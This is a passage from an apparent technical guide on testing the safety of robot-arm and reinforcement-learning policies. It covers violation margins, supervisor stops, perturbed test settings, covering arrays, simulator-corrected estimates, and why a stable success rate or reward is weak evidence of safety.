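In simulated versions of the tableware scenes, the three policies had no violations in 180 runs, compared with 57 in 180 on the real arm. Across all twelve combinations of task, policy and conditions, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring, since software judged the simulated runs and a person judged the real ones. The scenes also matched only approximately.

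The last two rows show that violations can fall without a clear gain in safety. In the drawer task, GR00T N1.6's violations fell from 21 to 4, but runs with neither a success nor a violation rose from 8 to 25. The robot may have moved more carefully or stopped reaching the drawer. The published counts for the real arm don't include whether the robot touched anything, so we can't tell which.

### A separate grade for deployability

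*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that tried to measure safety separately from performance in policies for a robot arm that plays air hockey. Most teams used reinforcement learning. In each episode, a policy received 3 penalty points if the mallet left its permitted area or height, 2 if a joint went beyond its position limit, and 1 if a joint moved too fast. It could also receive up to 2 penalty points for computing its actions too slowly.

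In the qualifying stage, the organisers added up these points over 1,000 simulated episodes. A policy with at most 500 points counted as "deployable", one with up to 1,500 as "improvable", and anything above that as "non-deployable". The organisers ranked teams by playing performance only within each grade.

Measuring harm separately from task success stops a team from compensating for unsafe movements by scoring more goals, but the violation total still merges different kinds of violation. A policy could count as deployable if it either exceeded a joint's speed limit in half of all episodes or let its mallet leave the permitted area in 166 of 1,000 episodes. Publishing the number of episodes with each kind of violation would let a robot's owner apply stricter limits.

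The grades came entirely from simulation. The top three teams then played on the real arms, and all did considerably worse than in the simulator. The organisers had to add another layer of safety software and do much of the tuning by hand, so they left the real matches out of the final result. Liu and colleagues also warn that policies that learn safety from penalties in the reward can respect the limits in familiar situations but may fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ones.

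### A checklist for every run

Simulators give the position of every object and the force of every contact, but on hardware somebody usually has to watch the robot. Since the evaluator has to be there anyway, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that they fill in a list of yes-or-no questions during each run. The team used such a list to test three imitation-trained policies that controlled a pair of arms flipping and serving a pancake.

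| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |
| Flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Collided with something | 0 of 18 | 2 of 17 | 0 of 23 |
| 95% upper bound on the collision rate | 15% | 33% | 12% |

Policy C had by far the lowest success rate but no collisions. It flipped the pancake every time and usually failed when picking it up again, so it wasn't idle. The upper bounds on the collision rates, calculated from the counts, are too high and too close together to show which policy collides least. Policy C has the lowest bound only because it had the most runs.

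Scoring criteria need precise wording. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe watching a robot pour ice into a sink, put the cup down and tip it over. Two of the three observers considered this a failure and the third a success. They advise writing the criteria before the test and having a different person do the scoring, because a second person will notice ambiguities.

Whether a robot collided with anything is ambiguous in the same way. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) object in *RoboPRO* that simply recording contact does not distinguish nudging a cup 2 mm from sweeping it off the table. In their simulated benchmark, a collision with an object counts only if the object moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). A collision with furniture counts only if the robot keeps pushing with more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water.

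Such thresholds can change the results considerably. Huang and colleagues compared their software's assessments with a human reviewer's at different thresholds. The assessments matched in every case when the software allowed up to one second of forbidden contact, but in only 75% of cases when it allowed two seconds.

The limits in RoboPRO are a reasonable starting point for boxes and cans, but a wine glass at the edge of a table needs a stricter limit. The RoboPRO limits are not suitable for contact with people, where the acceptable force depends on the part of the body. For human contact, a team should start from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots.

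For the pushing arm, the checklist could be:

- Did the arm touch the puck?
- Did the puck end within 7 cm of the target?
- Did the arm touch anything other than the puck and the table?
- Did any other object fall, or move more than 1 cm?
- What was the highest force on the wrist sensor?
- Did a person or a protective system stop the run, and why?

The evaluator should answer all six questions after every run, including the successful ones. Marks on the table make the fourth question easy to answer, and a video lets a second person check the answers.

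### How close a run came to a limit

Recording force as a number shows how close a run came to breaking the limit. The *margin* is how far the worst measurement in a run is within the limit. If the limit is 10 newtons and the force peaks at 7, the margin is 3 newtons. A negative margin means the run violated the limit. The same measure works for joint load or distance to an obstacle.

Suppose two policies each complete 20 runs without exceeding 10 newtons. If the test records only whether each run exceeded that limit, both policies get the same upper bound of 13.9% on their violation rate. But if peak forces were between 3 and 5 newtons for one policy and between 8 and 9.8 for the other, the second has little room for a heavier puck or a rougher table. Measuring the margin below the limit is useful in small tests for the same reason that graded scores can shorten a comparison, although using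 margins to bound the rate of rare violations requires assumptions about the tail of their distribution.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculated a margin on hardware for imitation-trained policies that pushed a bowl. They wanted the robot not to touch the table while pushing. A sensor on the gripper read about 20 without contact and more than 500 with contact, and the arm's joint angles gave the gripper's height *z* above the table. Their rule was that whenever the contact reading is above 100, *z* must be above 0.25. (The heights are apparently in metres.)

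The robot can satisfy this rule at any moment in two ways, by not being in contact or by being high enough. The margin at that moment is therefore the larger of the two separate margins, and the margin for the whole run is the lowest value it ever reaches:

margin = minimum over the run of max(100 − contact reading, *z* − 0.25).

The table works this out for three invented runs.

| Run | Contact reading at the worst moment | Height at that moment | Margin |
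|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the bowl | 20 | 0.24 | 80 |
| Pushes the bowl, stays high enough | 500 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Pushes the bowl, dips too low | 500 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The real results fell into the same two groups, with some runs near 80 and the rest near 0. The policy with the most runs near 80 also missed the bowl most often, nine times. Ranking policies by average margin would reward it for not doing the task. The average would also be meaningless because it combines sensor units with heights. It is better to count the runs without contact separately and report the margin, in centimetres, for the others.

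A margin doesn't help detect harm from something it doesn't measure. The rule for the bowl uses the height of the gripper, so a run could have a good margin even if the arm's elbow hit a lamp or the bowl tipped over. A force sensor at the wrist doesn't register a collision at the elbow, and a sensor that takes 50 readings a second can miss the peak of a knock that lasts a few milliseconds.

Some harm happens only after the robot has finished its task. Luo and colleagues kept each simulation running for five seconds after a success to detect objects that slid or fell later. Doing the same on a physical robot would add about four minutes to a test of fifty runs.

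### When somebody stops the run

In the *ManiGuard* simulations, a run continued after a violation, so breaking a limit did not affect whether the task succeeded. On hardware, the supervisor will press the stop button when the arm is about to hit something valuable. The run then ends with neither a success nor a violation, the same outcome as for a robot that never moved, so a policy can look harmless because the supervisor stopped it in time.

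Suppose fifty runs include one violation and four stops by the supervisor. The upper bound on the violation rate depends on how the team treats the stopped runs.

| Treatment of the four stopped runs | Violations | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as harmless | 1 of 50 | 9.1% |
| Leave them out | 1 of 46 | 9.9% |
| Count them as violations | 5 of 50 | 19.9% |

Leaving out the stopped runs removes the ones that looked most dangerous. Counting every stop as a violation is likely to overstate the violation rate, because some stops were probably false alarms, but it is still the safer choice for a robot that will work alone. If the robot will always have a supervisor, stops are part of normal operation, and their rate matters too. At 500 episodes a day, four stops in fifty runs would mean 40 stops a day.

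The number of stops also depends on the supervisor, since a nervous one will stop more runs and record fewer violations. The same person should supervise both policies in a comparison without knowing which is running, and should follow a written rule about when to stop. After each stop, the supervisor should write down what seemed about to happen.

A stop also affects the margin. If the supervisor stopped the arm 3 cm from a glass, the smallest distance on record is 3 cm, but the arm might have come closer without the stop. The team should record the margin as "3 cm or less" and not average it with the margins from completed runs.

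Software that limits the robot's speed or overrides its commands can hide violations in the same way. The team should log each time the software intervenes and report the number alongside the supervisor's stops. The results describe the policy and the software together, so the team has to repeat the test if it changes the software.

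## Which perturbed settings to test, on hardware and in simulation

In the *ManiGuard* tableware task, violations appeared when the testers changed the conditions, and more runs in the normal arrangement would not have revealed them. But a team with fifty runs can't try every change, so it has to choose which settings to test on hardware and which to test in simulation.

### A thousand successes and an unfamiliar towel

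In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) taught robots eight tasks, including folding towels, pouring nuts and pushing a T-shaped block into a slot. The researchers first trained the policies on human demonstrations, then improved them with reinforcement learning on the real robots. In the final tests, the policies succeeded in all 1,000 episodes.

The objects started at random positions, but other conditions stayed normal. The total combines 450 episodes with a slower version of the controller and 550 with a faster one. The perfect record excludes the faster version on one task, removing a squeezed orange half from a juicer. Lei and colleagues judged that test unsafe because the task already involved abrupt jumps in the arm's position and the faster version made them worse.

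They then changed the surroundings or the objects, without retraining.

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pouring water instead of nuts | 90% |
| Pushing the block on a surface with less friction | 100% |
| Pushing the block among extra objects | 80% |
| Bowling on a rougher surface | 100% |
| Folding a towel of unfamiliar shape | 80% |
| Folding a box of unfamiliar shape from an unfamiliar angle | 90% |
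| Average | 90% |

In another series, people interfered while the robot worked. They pulled on the towel, turned a nut against the robot's hand for up to four seconds, and dragged the block away. Success averaged 96% over five such tests.

Lei and colleagues don't state how many runs they used to calculate each of these percentages. Ten per setting seems likely, because all eleven percentages are multiples of 10% and a 90% success rate requires at least ten runs. That would mean 54 successes in 60 runs with changed conditions and 48 in 50 with interference.

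Although ten runs are very few, they are informative for the towel. The faster controller had folded familiar towels successfully in all 250 runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 1.2%. Another 250 successful folds would have halved that bound but given no information about other shapes. About ten runs with an unfamiliar shape produced two failures, whereas the two controllers together had folded familiar towels 300 times without failing. If shape made no difference, two failures among all these runs would both fall in the ten with the unfamiliar shape only about once in a thousand times.

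The 90% average also leaves out three changes for which Lei and colleagues report results only after one to three hours of extra training. Even after that training, pouring from a new container succeeded only 60% of the time. A buyer who wants to use the policy as delivered would need to know its success rate with that container before the extra training.

The juicing robot also served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. This is good evidence about that mall, but all the episodes run there count as only one new setting.

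### An identical robot and a rearranged laboratory

Two robots of the same design can also give different results. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that plays video games using a camera to view the screen and three motors to move a joystick. The researchers trained policies for six games directly on one machine, for six hours per game. They then saved the policies and tested them on that machine and on another of the same design with its own joystick.

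All six policies scored lower on the other machine than on the one used for training. If the two machines were interchangeable, the chance of this happening would be only 1 in 64. The difference was largest in games that depend on precise timing. In Pong, the policy moved its paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

A policy trained on one robot can adapt to that robot's quirks, so this result may overstate the loss for a policy trained in simulation. Two machines are also too few to estimate how much a third would differ. Still, a team planning to install one policy on ten arms should test it on at least one arm not used in training.

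In two games, Javed and colleagues let the policy keep learning after the switch, and its performance improved. This may be a good way to adapt a robot, but the team then has to retest the policy, as after any retraining.

The setting can also change unintentionally. The imitation-trained shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before a laboratory reorganisation and in none of 8 afterwards. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had repeated the same four starting arrangements, so they could rule out harder starting positions and suspect the surroundings. Eight runs were enough to detect such a large drop, because a policy that still succeeded 65% of the time would fail all eight less than once in 4,000 such tests.

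Their matched runs showed that something had changed but did not identify the cause. They mention that sunlight and backgrounds can shift without a person noticing, and a moved camera is another possible cause. A team can make this a routine check by marking a few reference arrangements on the table and repeating them at the start of each session. Eight reference runs will catch a collapse like this one but would easily miss a fall from 65% to 50%.

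### Typical settings and deliberately hard ones

A team can estimate a policy's average success rate by sampling settings in the proportions the robot will meet in use. To find out where the policy fails, it can instead pick settings that look difficult, such as the heaviest puck on the stickiest surface. A single failure in these settings is useful, but the average success rate across them depends on which ones the team picked.

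*RL-100*'s average of 90% depends on which perturbed settings were tested. With the same policies, the average would be 92.5% without the two folding tests, and a few more tests like the one with extra objects on the table would pull it down towards 80%.

Averaging over typical and hard settings is worse because the result also depends on how the team divided its runs between them. If a policy succeeds in 90% of typical runs and 40% of hard ones, its average is 65% when the runs are split evenly and 80% when four-fifths of them are typical.

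| Typical runs | Hard runs | Successes | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 36 + 4 | 80% |
| 30 | 20 | 27 + 8 | 70% |
| 20 | 30 | 18 + 12 | 60% |

None of these combined rates predicts how the robot will perform at work. The team can combine the two results properly only if it knows how often the hard settings occur. If they make up 2% of all jobs and the typical runs represent the other 98%, the weighted average is 89%. If the team doesn't know how often they occur, it should report the two groups separately. It should also decide which group each setting belongs to before running it, since a team that decides afterwards will be tempted to call a setting "hard" because the policy failed there.

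Even hard settings should be ones the robot could plausibly encounter. If the arm's specification allows objects of up to 1 kg, 1 kg is a natural hard setting. A run at 1.2 kg can show whether the policy has margin beyond the specification, but a failure there isn't a reason to reject it.

### What to change

These are the usual candidates for an arm that handles objects.

| What changes | Example | In a simulator |
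|---|---|---|
| Placement | A target at the edge of the arm's reach | Easy |
| Appearance | A cup of another colour | Easy to change, but simulated images may not look real |
| Lighting | Afternoon sun across the table | Easy to change, but simulated images may not look real |
| Camera | A mount knocked sideways by 2 cm | Easy |
| Payload | The heaviest object in the specification | Easy |
| Friction | A wet or dusty surface | Easy to change, but simulated contact is approximate |
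| Delay | A slower computer or network | Easy |
| Robot unit | Another arm of the same model | Hard, because nobody knows exactly how the units differ |

The team can shorten the list of settings by checking what the policy senses. A policy that receives only joint angles can't react to lighting. In *RL-100*, the cameras supplied the 3D positions of 512 or 1,024 points without colour, so a differently coloured cup would look almost the same to the policy. A shiny cup or strong sunlight could still disturb the depth camera. Where possible, the team should base the size of each change on measurements, such as the weights of the objects the robot will carry.

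### Changes that only matter together

The simplest plan is to start from the normal setting and change one thing at a time. If a run fails, the cause is clear. But this plan can miss failures that occur only when two things change at once.

Suppose a gripper squeezes an object between two fingers, each pressing with 10 newtons. Friction can support a weight of up to 2 × 10 × μ newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient. The gripper can hold a dry object with μ = 0.5 if it weighs less than 10 newtons, but a wet one with μ = 0.3 only if it weighs less than 6 newtons.

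| | Dry (holds up to 10 N) | Wet (holds up to 6 N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg object (4.9 N) | Holds | Holds |
| 0.8 kg object (7.8 N) | Holds | Drops |

If a robot drops every object that is both heavy and wet but no others, a team that tests a normal object, then a heavy one, then a wet one will see no failures.

Changes don't always interact like this. In the tests with table heights and camera positions, their effects roughly added up. Interactions are most likely when each change brings the robot closer to the same threshold, such as the grip limit here.

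Testing every combination is impractical because eight axes with two values each, normal and changed, give 256 settings. Changing one axis at a time takes nine settings, including the normal one. Six settings are enough to include every pair of changes if they change several axes at once.

| Setting | What differs from normal |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Placement, appearance, lighting, camera, payload |
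| 3 | Placement, appearance, friction, delay, robot unit |
| 4 | Lighting, camera, friction, delay |
| 5 | Placement, lighting, payload, friction, robot unit |
| 6 | Appearance, camera, payload, delay, robot unit |

For any two axes, at least one of these settings changes both, one changes only the first, one changes only the second, and one changes neither. Software testers use such tables, called *covering arrays*, to check programs with many options. Setting 5 combines a heavy load with a slippery surface. Suppose the team does eight runs per setting, or 48 in all. If that combination caused a failure in half of its runs, the team would almost certainly see at least one failure in setting 5. If it caused a failure in only a tenth of them, there would be a 43% chance of seeing none.

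A failure in setting 5, however, could come from any of five changes, or from any of ten pairs of changes. The team can narrow these down by returning some of the axes to normal and running the setting again. The method also doesn't guarantee that the test includes every combination of three changes, and one change could sometimes hide the effect of another. Lei and colleagues accepted a milder version of this trade-off when they tested the robot on an unfamiliar box turned 60 to 90 degrees from its usual direction. The robot succeeded in nine of ten attempts, which suggests that it can cope with both changes, but the one failure can't be attributed to either.

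Each axis differs from normal in half of these six hard settings, which is unlikely in the robot's real work, so the average success rate across them doesn't estimate the success rate in use.

### A grid of noise levels

A team can test many more settings in simulation than on hardware, and run far more episodes in each. *CORE-RL* adds random noise to the policy's observations and to the actions it sends, at three levels each, and runs 10,000 episodes for each of the nine combinations. An episode fails if the robot doesn't complete its task or if it exceeds a safety budget.

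The table shows one of their results, for a simulated car trained by reinforcement learning with a limit on unsafe behaviour. Each cell gives the observed failure rate, with the upper bound in brackets.

| Action noise | No observation noise | Observation noise 0.05 | Observation noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60% (5.10%) | 74.1% (75.1%) | 83.4% (84.2%) |
| 0.05 | 4.44% (4.93%) | 74.3% (75.3%) | 84.2% (85.0%) |
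| 0.10 | 4.35% (4.84%) | 74.8% (75.8%) | 84.2% (85.0%) |

A small amount of observation noise ruined the policy, while action noise made practically no difference, whether alone or combined with observation noise. This suggests using more of the later hardware runs to test cameras and sensors, and fewer to test motors. The grid of noise settings took 90,000 episodes, which would take a physical robot about two months running nonstop at one minute per episode.

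If each of the nine bounds has up to a 10% chance of being too low, and the episodes in different cells are independent, the chance that all nine hold can be as low as 0.9⁹, or 39%. GS and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which raises the confidence level of each bound to 98.9% so that all nine hold with at least 90% confidence.

The acceptance limit is a 5% failure rate. The noise-free cell has an upper bound of about 4.9% when taken alone, but the correction raises it to 5.10%, so the cell fails. Chance explains why the car fails here but passes in the two cells below, where its motors are noisy. The observed rates in the three cells differ by at most 0.25 percentage points, and the standard error of such a difference is about 0.3. GS and colleagues also ran the noise-free condition in two other grids, where the car failed in 4.81% and 4.59% of episodes. A map that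 shows only passes and failures exaggerates tiny differences near the limit, so it is better to print the bounds.

The correction also covers only one grid for one policy. GS and colleagues tested the same car on further grids with other kinds of noise, different masses and friction, and delayed actions, and corrected each grid separately. Anyone who searches all the grids for a passing cell needs a stricter correction. The bounds apply only at the noise levels tested. The failure rate rises from 5% with no observation noise to 74% at a level of 0.05, and the grid doesn't show where between those levels the rise occurs.

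On hardware, a grid of settings leaves too few runs in each one to bound its failure rate tightly. If a policy succeeds in all five runs in each of nine settings, those 45 runs bound the failure rate at 5% for an equal mix of the settings, at 90% confidence. At the same confidence, the bound that holds for every setting at once is 59%.

Random noise doesn't imitate every real fault well. For example, a camera knocked out of position gives the same error at every step, while random errors partly cancel out over time. GS and colleagues say their method still needs testing in a real deployment.

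### Searching for the edge of failure

A grid assigns as many episodes to settings where the policy obviously works or fails as to the settings in between. An *adaptive search* uses each result to choose the next setting. The simplest version for one axis is repeated halving. If the car passes with no observation noise and fails at a level of 0.05, the next test uses 0.025. The test after that uses 0.0375 if the car passes and 0.0125 if it fails. After six tests, the noise level at which the car starts to fail lies within a range narrower than 0.001, whereas an evenly spaced grid would need more than 50 cells for the same precision.

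The same method works on hardware when the team can run only a few tests. Suppose an arm can lift 100 g but not 800 g, and the team has six weights in between. Halving finds where the arm starts to fail by testing three of them, which takes 24 runs instead of 48 at eight runs per weight. Results near that limit will be ambiguous because the policy succeeds about as often as it fails, and one unlucky batch can make the team search the wrong half of the remaining weights. The team should repeat the tests at the last two weights before trusting the answer.

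Halving also assumes that a larger change makes the task harder, which isn't always true. In *CORE-RL*, another car policy, trained without a safety limit, failed in 19.5% of episodes with no delay and 12.4% when its actions arrived five steps late. Raising friction from 75% to 125% of its normal value increased that policy's failure rate from 18% to 22% but reduced a third policy's from 18% to 11%. A team should therefore try a few widely spaced values before narrowing the search, rather than assume that a slippery floor is the hard case because it would be for a person.

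With several axes, the edge between passing and failing becomes a curve or a surface. The search can then use the same kind of statistical model as the adaptive tests of table height and camera position, but choose the setting where the predicted pass or fail outcome is least certain. If the aim is only to find failures, the search can instead move in the direction that shrinks the margin, which a record of passes alone doesn't reveal. For example, if the margin shrinks from 5 newtons to 2 as the load moves off-centre, the search can move the load further off-centre.

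The share of failures among the searched settings does not estimate how often the policy will fail in deployment, whatever the search method, because the search deliberately targets settings that cause failures. If a search finds 40 failing settings in 200 attempts, the team still has to estimate how often the robot will meet such settings to learn how much they matter. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, since it may have missed the settings that cause failures or stopped too early.

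A search in simulation will also find faults in the simulator as readily as faults in the policy. If simulated objects slip through the gripper's fingers at one angle, the search will move towards that angle. The team should therefore recreate a few of the worst simulated settings on the real robot, starting at low speed and with nothing breakable nearby. If the real robot fails there too, the search has found a weakness in the policy that random testing could easily have missed. If it succeeds, the simulated failure may be due to a fault in the simulator.

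### Correcting a simulator with paired real runs

A simulator can also help estimate a policy's average success rate over typical settings, even if the simulated success rates are wrong. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* proposes SureSim, a method that uses a small number of real runs to correct the results of many simulated ones.

1. Draw test situations, each with an object and a starting position, at random from those the robot will meet.
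2. For *n* of them, run the policy both on the real robot and in a simulated copy of the same situation.
3. For a much larger number, *N*, run it only in simulation.
4. Average the simulated scores from the *N* situations.
5. Add the average difference, real score minus simulated score, from the *n* pairs.

Suppose a team has 50 pairs of real and simulated runs, plus 1,000 further simulated runs. In the pairs, the real robot succeeds 38 times (76%) and the simulated one 42 times (84%), so the simulator overestimates success by 8 points. In the other 1,000 runs, the simulated robot succeeds 81% of the time, so the corrected estimate is 81% minus 8 points, or 73%. This is lower than the 76% from the real runs alone because the simulated robot succeeded less often in the larger sample than in the pairs, which indicates that the 50 paired situations were slightly easier than average.

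The estimate has two sources of error, and their variances add up:

variance = (variance of simulated scores)/*N* + (variance of real − simulated)/*n*.

With the real runs alone, the variance of the estimate would be (variance of real scores)/*n*. With 1,000 simulated runs, the first term is tiny, so the method helps if the difference between the real and simulated scores varies less than the real score. That depends on how often the real and simulated outcomes differ in the same situation. Throughout the table, the real robot succeeds 38 times and the simulated one 42 times, and only the number of situations where their outcomes differ changes.

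| Pairs that disagree, out of 50 | Standard error | Real runs needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 points | 112 |
| 6 | 4.9 points | 75 |
| 8 | 5.7 points | 57 |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 45 |

The 50 real runs alone give a standard error of 6.0 points. With about nine disagreements, adding the simulator doesn't reduce that error, and with ten it makes the estimate worse.

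A simulator can save more than half of the real runs if it fails in the same situations as the real robot, even if it is too optimistic by 8 points. The size of the bias doesn't matter, so a simulator with exactly the right average is still useless if its failures occur in unrelated situations.

A weight on the simulated part prevents the loss. The estimate is then

real average + *w* × (simulated average over the *N* situations − simulated average over the *n* pairs).

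With *w* = 1 this is the calculation above, and with *w* = 0 it ignores the simulator. If the team chooses the best weight and *N* is very large, the share of real runs saved is the square of the correlation between real and simulated scores, so a correlation of 0.5 saves 25%. With ten disagreements in the example, the correlation is 0.39, and the best weight would still save about 15%.

For imitation-trained manipulation policies, SureSim reduced the hardware effort by roughly 20 to 25% while giving similar confidence intervals. That would cut a test of 50 episodes to about 40, but the team would have to build a simulated copy of each situation. This may be worthwhile if the team already has a good simulator or will test many policies on the same task. A team with one policy and no simulator would do better to run the extra ten episodes.

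The settings tested on hardware and in simulation have to come from the same distribution. If the operators use only convenient positions for the real runs, as they did for practical reasons in *Support-Constrained RL*, the correction may be wrong for other positions. For the same reason, settings chosen to be hard don't belong in the calculation.

The method is also of little use for rare harm. If all 50 pairs end without a violation in either version, they don't show whether simulated violations predict real ones. Even when violations are common enough to compare, simulation may predict them badly, as it did in the *ManiGuard* tests.

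## Whether low variance across settings is evidence of safety

Nearly identical results across several test settings are some evidence that a policy is safe. But this inference rests on assumptions that a small test rarely checks.

### The argument at its strongest

A bolt factory measures a few bolts from each batch. If the diameters agree to a hundredth of a millimetre across ten batches, made by different operators from different deliveries of steel, the manager expects the eleventh batch to fit too, and is usually right.

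The argument for a robot policy has the same form. A policy that behaves similarly with light and heavy pucks, and on smooth and rough tables, is insensitive to those differences. Conditions in use will differ from those in the test in similar ways, so the policy should behave as it did in the test. That behaviour was acceptable, so it will be acceptable in use too.

The argument needs five premises:

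1. The quantity that stayed the same tracks harm.
2. Its level is acceptable.
3. The test gives a good estimate of the spread.
4. The test is long enough for rare events to appear.
5. The tested settings stand for the conditions of use.

All five assumptions are reasonable for bolts, because the diameter determines whether a bolt fits, a drawing gives the permitted range, and the factory has measured thousands of bolts from the same machine. Any of these assumptions can be false for a robot tested fifty times.

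### A steady rate of harm

Suppose policy P exceeds a force limit in 5% of runs in each of five settings, while policy Q exceeds it in 5% of runs in one setting and never in the other four.

| | Violation rate in the five settings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Policy Q | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 5% | 1% | 2.2 points |

Q is at least as safe as P in every setting, even though P has no spread. A score that penalises spread can still rank P higher. If the team adds α times the standard deviation to the average violation rate and chooses the policy with the lower total, it will choose P whenever α is above 1.8.

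One reason to prefer P is that Q is evidently sensitive to something that differs between settings, so it might do much worse in a sixth setting, while P will probably stay at 5%. But if the sixth setting made up a tenth of the robot's work, Q would have to break the limit in more than 41% of runs there before its overall rate exceeded 5%.

These are true rates, which a team never sees directly. With 20 runs per setting, P's measured rates would typically differ by about 5 points through chance alone, and all five would agree in only about one test in seventy. P would therefore usually look less steady than Q. (Even without this noise, five settings give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation.)

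Policies similar to policy P have been found in simulation. Li and colleagues tested three imitation-trained policies under 13 kinds of perturbation, including blurred camera images, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. Each policy's success rate fell by an average of only 2 percentage points. But the policies made unsafe contact in 24% to 27% of episodes before the perturbations and 27% to 31% after them. The results were fairly stable, but few people would accept that rate of unsafe contact in a kitchen.

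### A measure that misses the harm

A stable success rate across settings is weak evidence of safety if a run can succeed while breaking a safety limit. In the *ManiGuard* simulations, Peng and colleagues found two policies that had almost the same success rate but violation rates six percentage points apart.

Averaging over perturbations can also hide changes that cancel out. The table breaks down Li and colleagues' results by type of perturbation. Each cell gives the change in the success rate, then the change in the share of episodes with unsafe contact, both in percentage points.

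| What changed | X-VLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and surfaces | 0, −1 | −1, +5 | 0, +3 |
| Camera image | +3, +4 | +3, +1 | +4, 0 |
| Wording of the instruction | −8, +1 | −6, +5 | −7, +5 |

For π0.5, the small average change combines a gain of 4 points with a loss of 7. The change in success also doesn't predict the change in harm very well. With reworded instructions, X-VLA's success fell by 8 points, but its unsafe contact rose by only 1 point. With unfamiliar objects, π0's success fell by only 1 point, but its unsafe contact rose by 5 points.

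A robot's movements can also change in ways that the success rate does not reflect. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) compared how imitation-trained policies moved in successful simulated runs. With the camera moved, two policies had similar success rates on one set of tasks, 69.7% and 68.0%. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 24% higher than with the normal camera for the first policy but only 3% higher for the second. High jerk puts stress on the arm. The first policy also opened and closed its gripper 38% more, compared with 2.5% more for the second. Extra gripper movement can mean that the robot dropped the object and picked it up again.

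Measuring spread only among successful runs can also make a robot look more consistent when it fails more often. Suppose a robot normally places a bowl in ten seconds, but in one run out of five it drops the bowl, recovers and takes twenty. If poor lighting stops it from recovering, the failure rate rises from zero to 20%, but every successful run takes ten seconds, so the measured spread falls to zero.

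In one group of tasks tested by Higham and colleagues, unfamiliar object layouts reduced a policy's success rate from 99% to 72%. The spread of its completion times, measured by the median absolute deviation among successful runs, also fell by 36%. Higham and colleagues suggest the exclusion of failed runs as one explanation for the smaller spread, although the unfamiliar layouts may instead have made the policy's responses more uniform.

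The return can mislead in a similar way. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) tested reinforcement learning policies that balance a pole on a simulated cart. The score was the average reward per step, and a run ended early if the policy failed. Under a strong, sustained push on the cart, one policy scored higher than the others because it failed quickly, leaving fewer steps to average over. A score that stays steady as the push gets stronger could therefore come from a policy that keeps the pole balanced or from one that drops it right away.

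### Return and violations when the dynamics change

Several studies of reinforcement learning report both return and safety violations after a change in the robot's physics, which shows whether one measure can substitute for the other. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023), Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues trained policies for five simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole and making a four-legged robot run. They then changed one physical property, such as the length of the pole or the density of the robot's torso. They counted a policy as safe if it broke a limit, such as one on joint angle, in an average of no more than 100 of the 1,000 steps in an episode.

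The table lists the training methods from highest to lowest reward. Reward and cost are relative to standard safe reinforcement learning, which trains with a limit on cost but in only one version of the physics.

| Training method | Reward | Cost | Safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization (training with varied physics) | 1.14 | 0.72 | 76% |
| Risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU) | 1.08 | 0.51 | 80% |
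| Optimal transport perturbations (the proposed method) | 1.06 | 0.34 | 87% |
| Adversary interferes 5% of the time | 1.05 | 0.48 | 82% |
| Domain randomization, varying a different property | 1.02 | 1.02 | 55% |
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 51% |
| Adversary interferes 10% of the time | 0.95 | 0.28 | 88% |

The method with the highest reward ranks fifth for safety, and the one with the lowest reward ranks first. Across all seven methods, the rank correlation between reward and the share of safe policies is −0.07, so a method's rank on reward is almost no help in predicting its rank on safety.

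*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant hardware evidence. It trained policies by reinforcement learning in simulation, then tested them with ten trials on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot and five on a remote-controlled race car. It compared plain domain randomization with its own method, which makes the policy more cautious wherever the simulator is unreliable.

On the four-legged robot, both policies earned less reward than in simulation, by about the same amount. But the policy trained with plain domain randomization far exceeded its safety budget, while the other stayed within it. Comparing only the rewards would have given no reason to prefer either policy. On the race car, lower reward did coincide with unsafe behavior. The policy trained with domain randomization often overshot its target, which reduced its reward, and it also broke the safety constraint.

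Domain randomization can produce an unsafe policy because it usually keeps the cost within budget only on average over the simulated versions of the robot. If the budget is 25, and a policy has a cost of 10 in nine versions and 100 in a tenth, its average cost is 19 and it passes. But it will exceed the budget on a real robot that resembles the tenth version.

As and colleagues also tried RAMU on the real Go1, with its default parameters. The robot followed its commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. In simulated tests by Queeney and colleagues, 80% of the RAMU policies were safe, but the tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

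Two other simulation studies found methods that did well on both measures. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy for the two-legged HalfCheetah had the highest return under changed dynamics and kept its peak cost below the limit, but the disturbance was milder in the test than in training (1.5 instead of 2.0). *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports a method that combined high return with few violations on all tasks, under dynamics not used in training. The other methods balanced return and violations much less consistently. During training, several methods that allowed no violations often had lower reward as a result.

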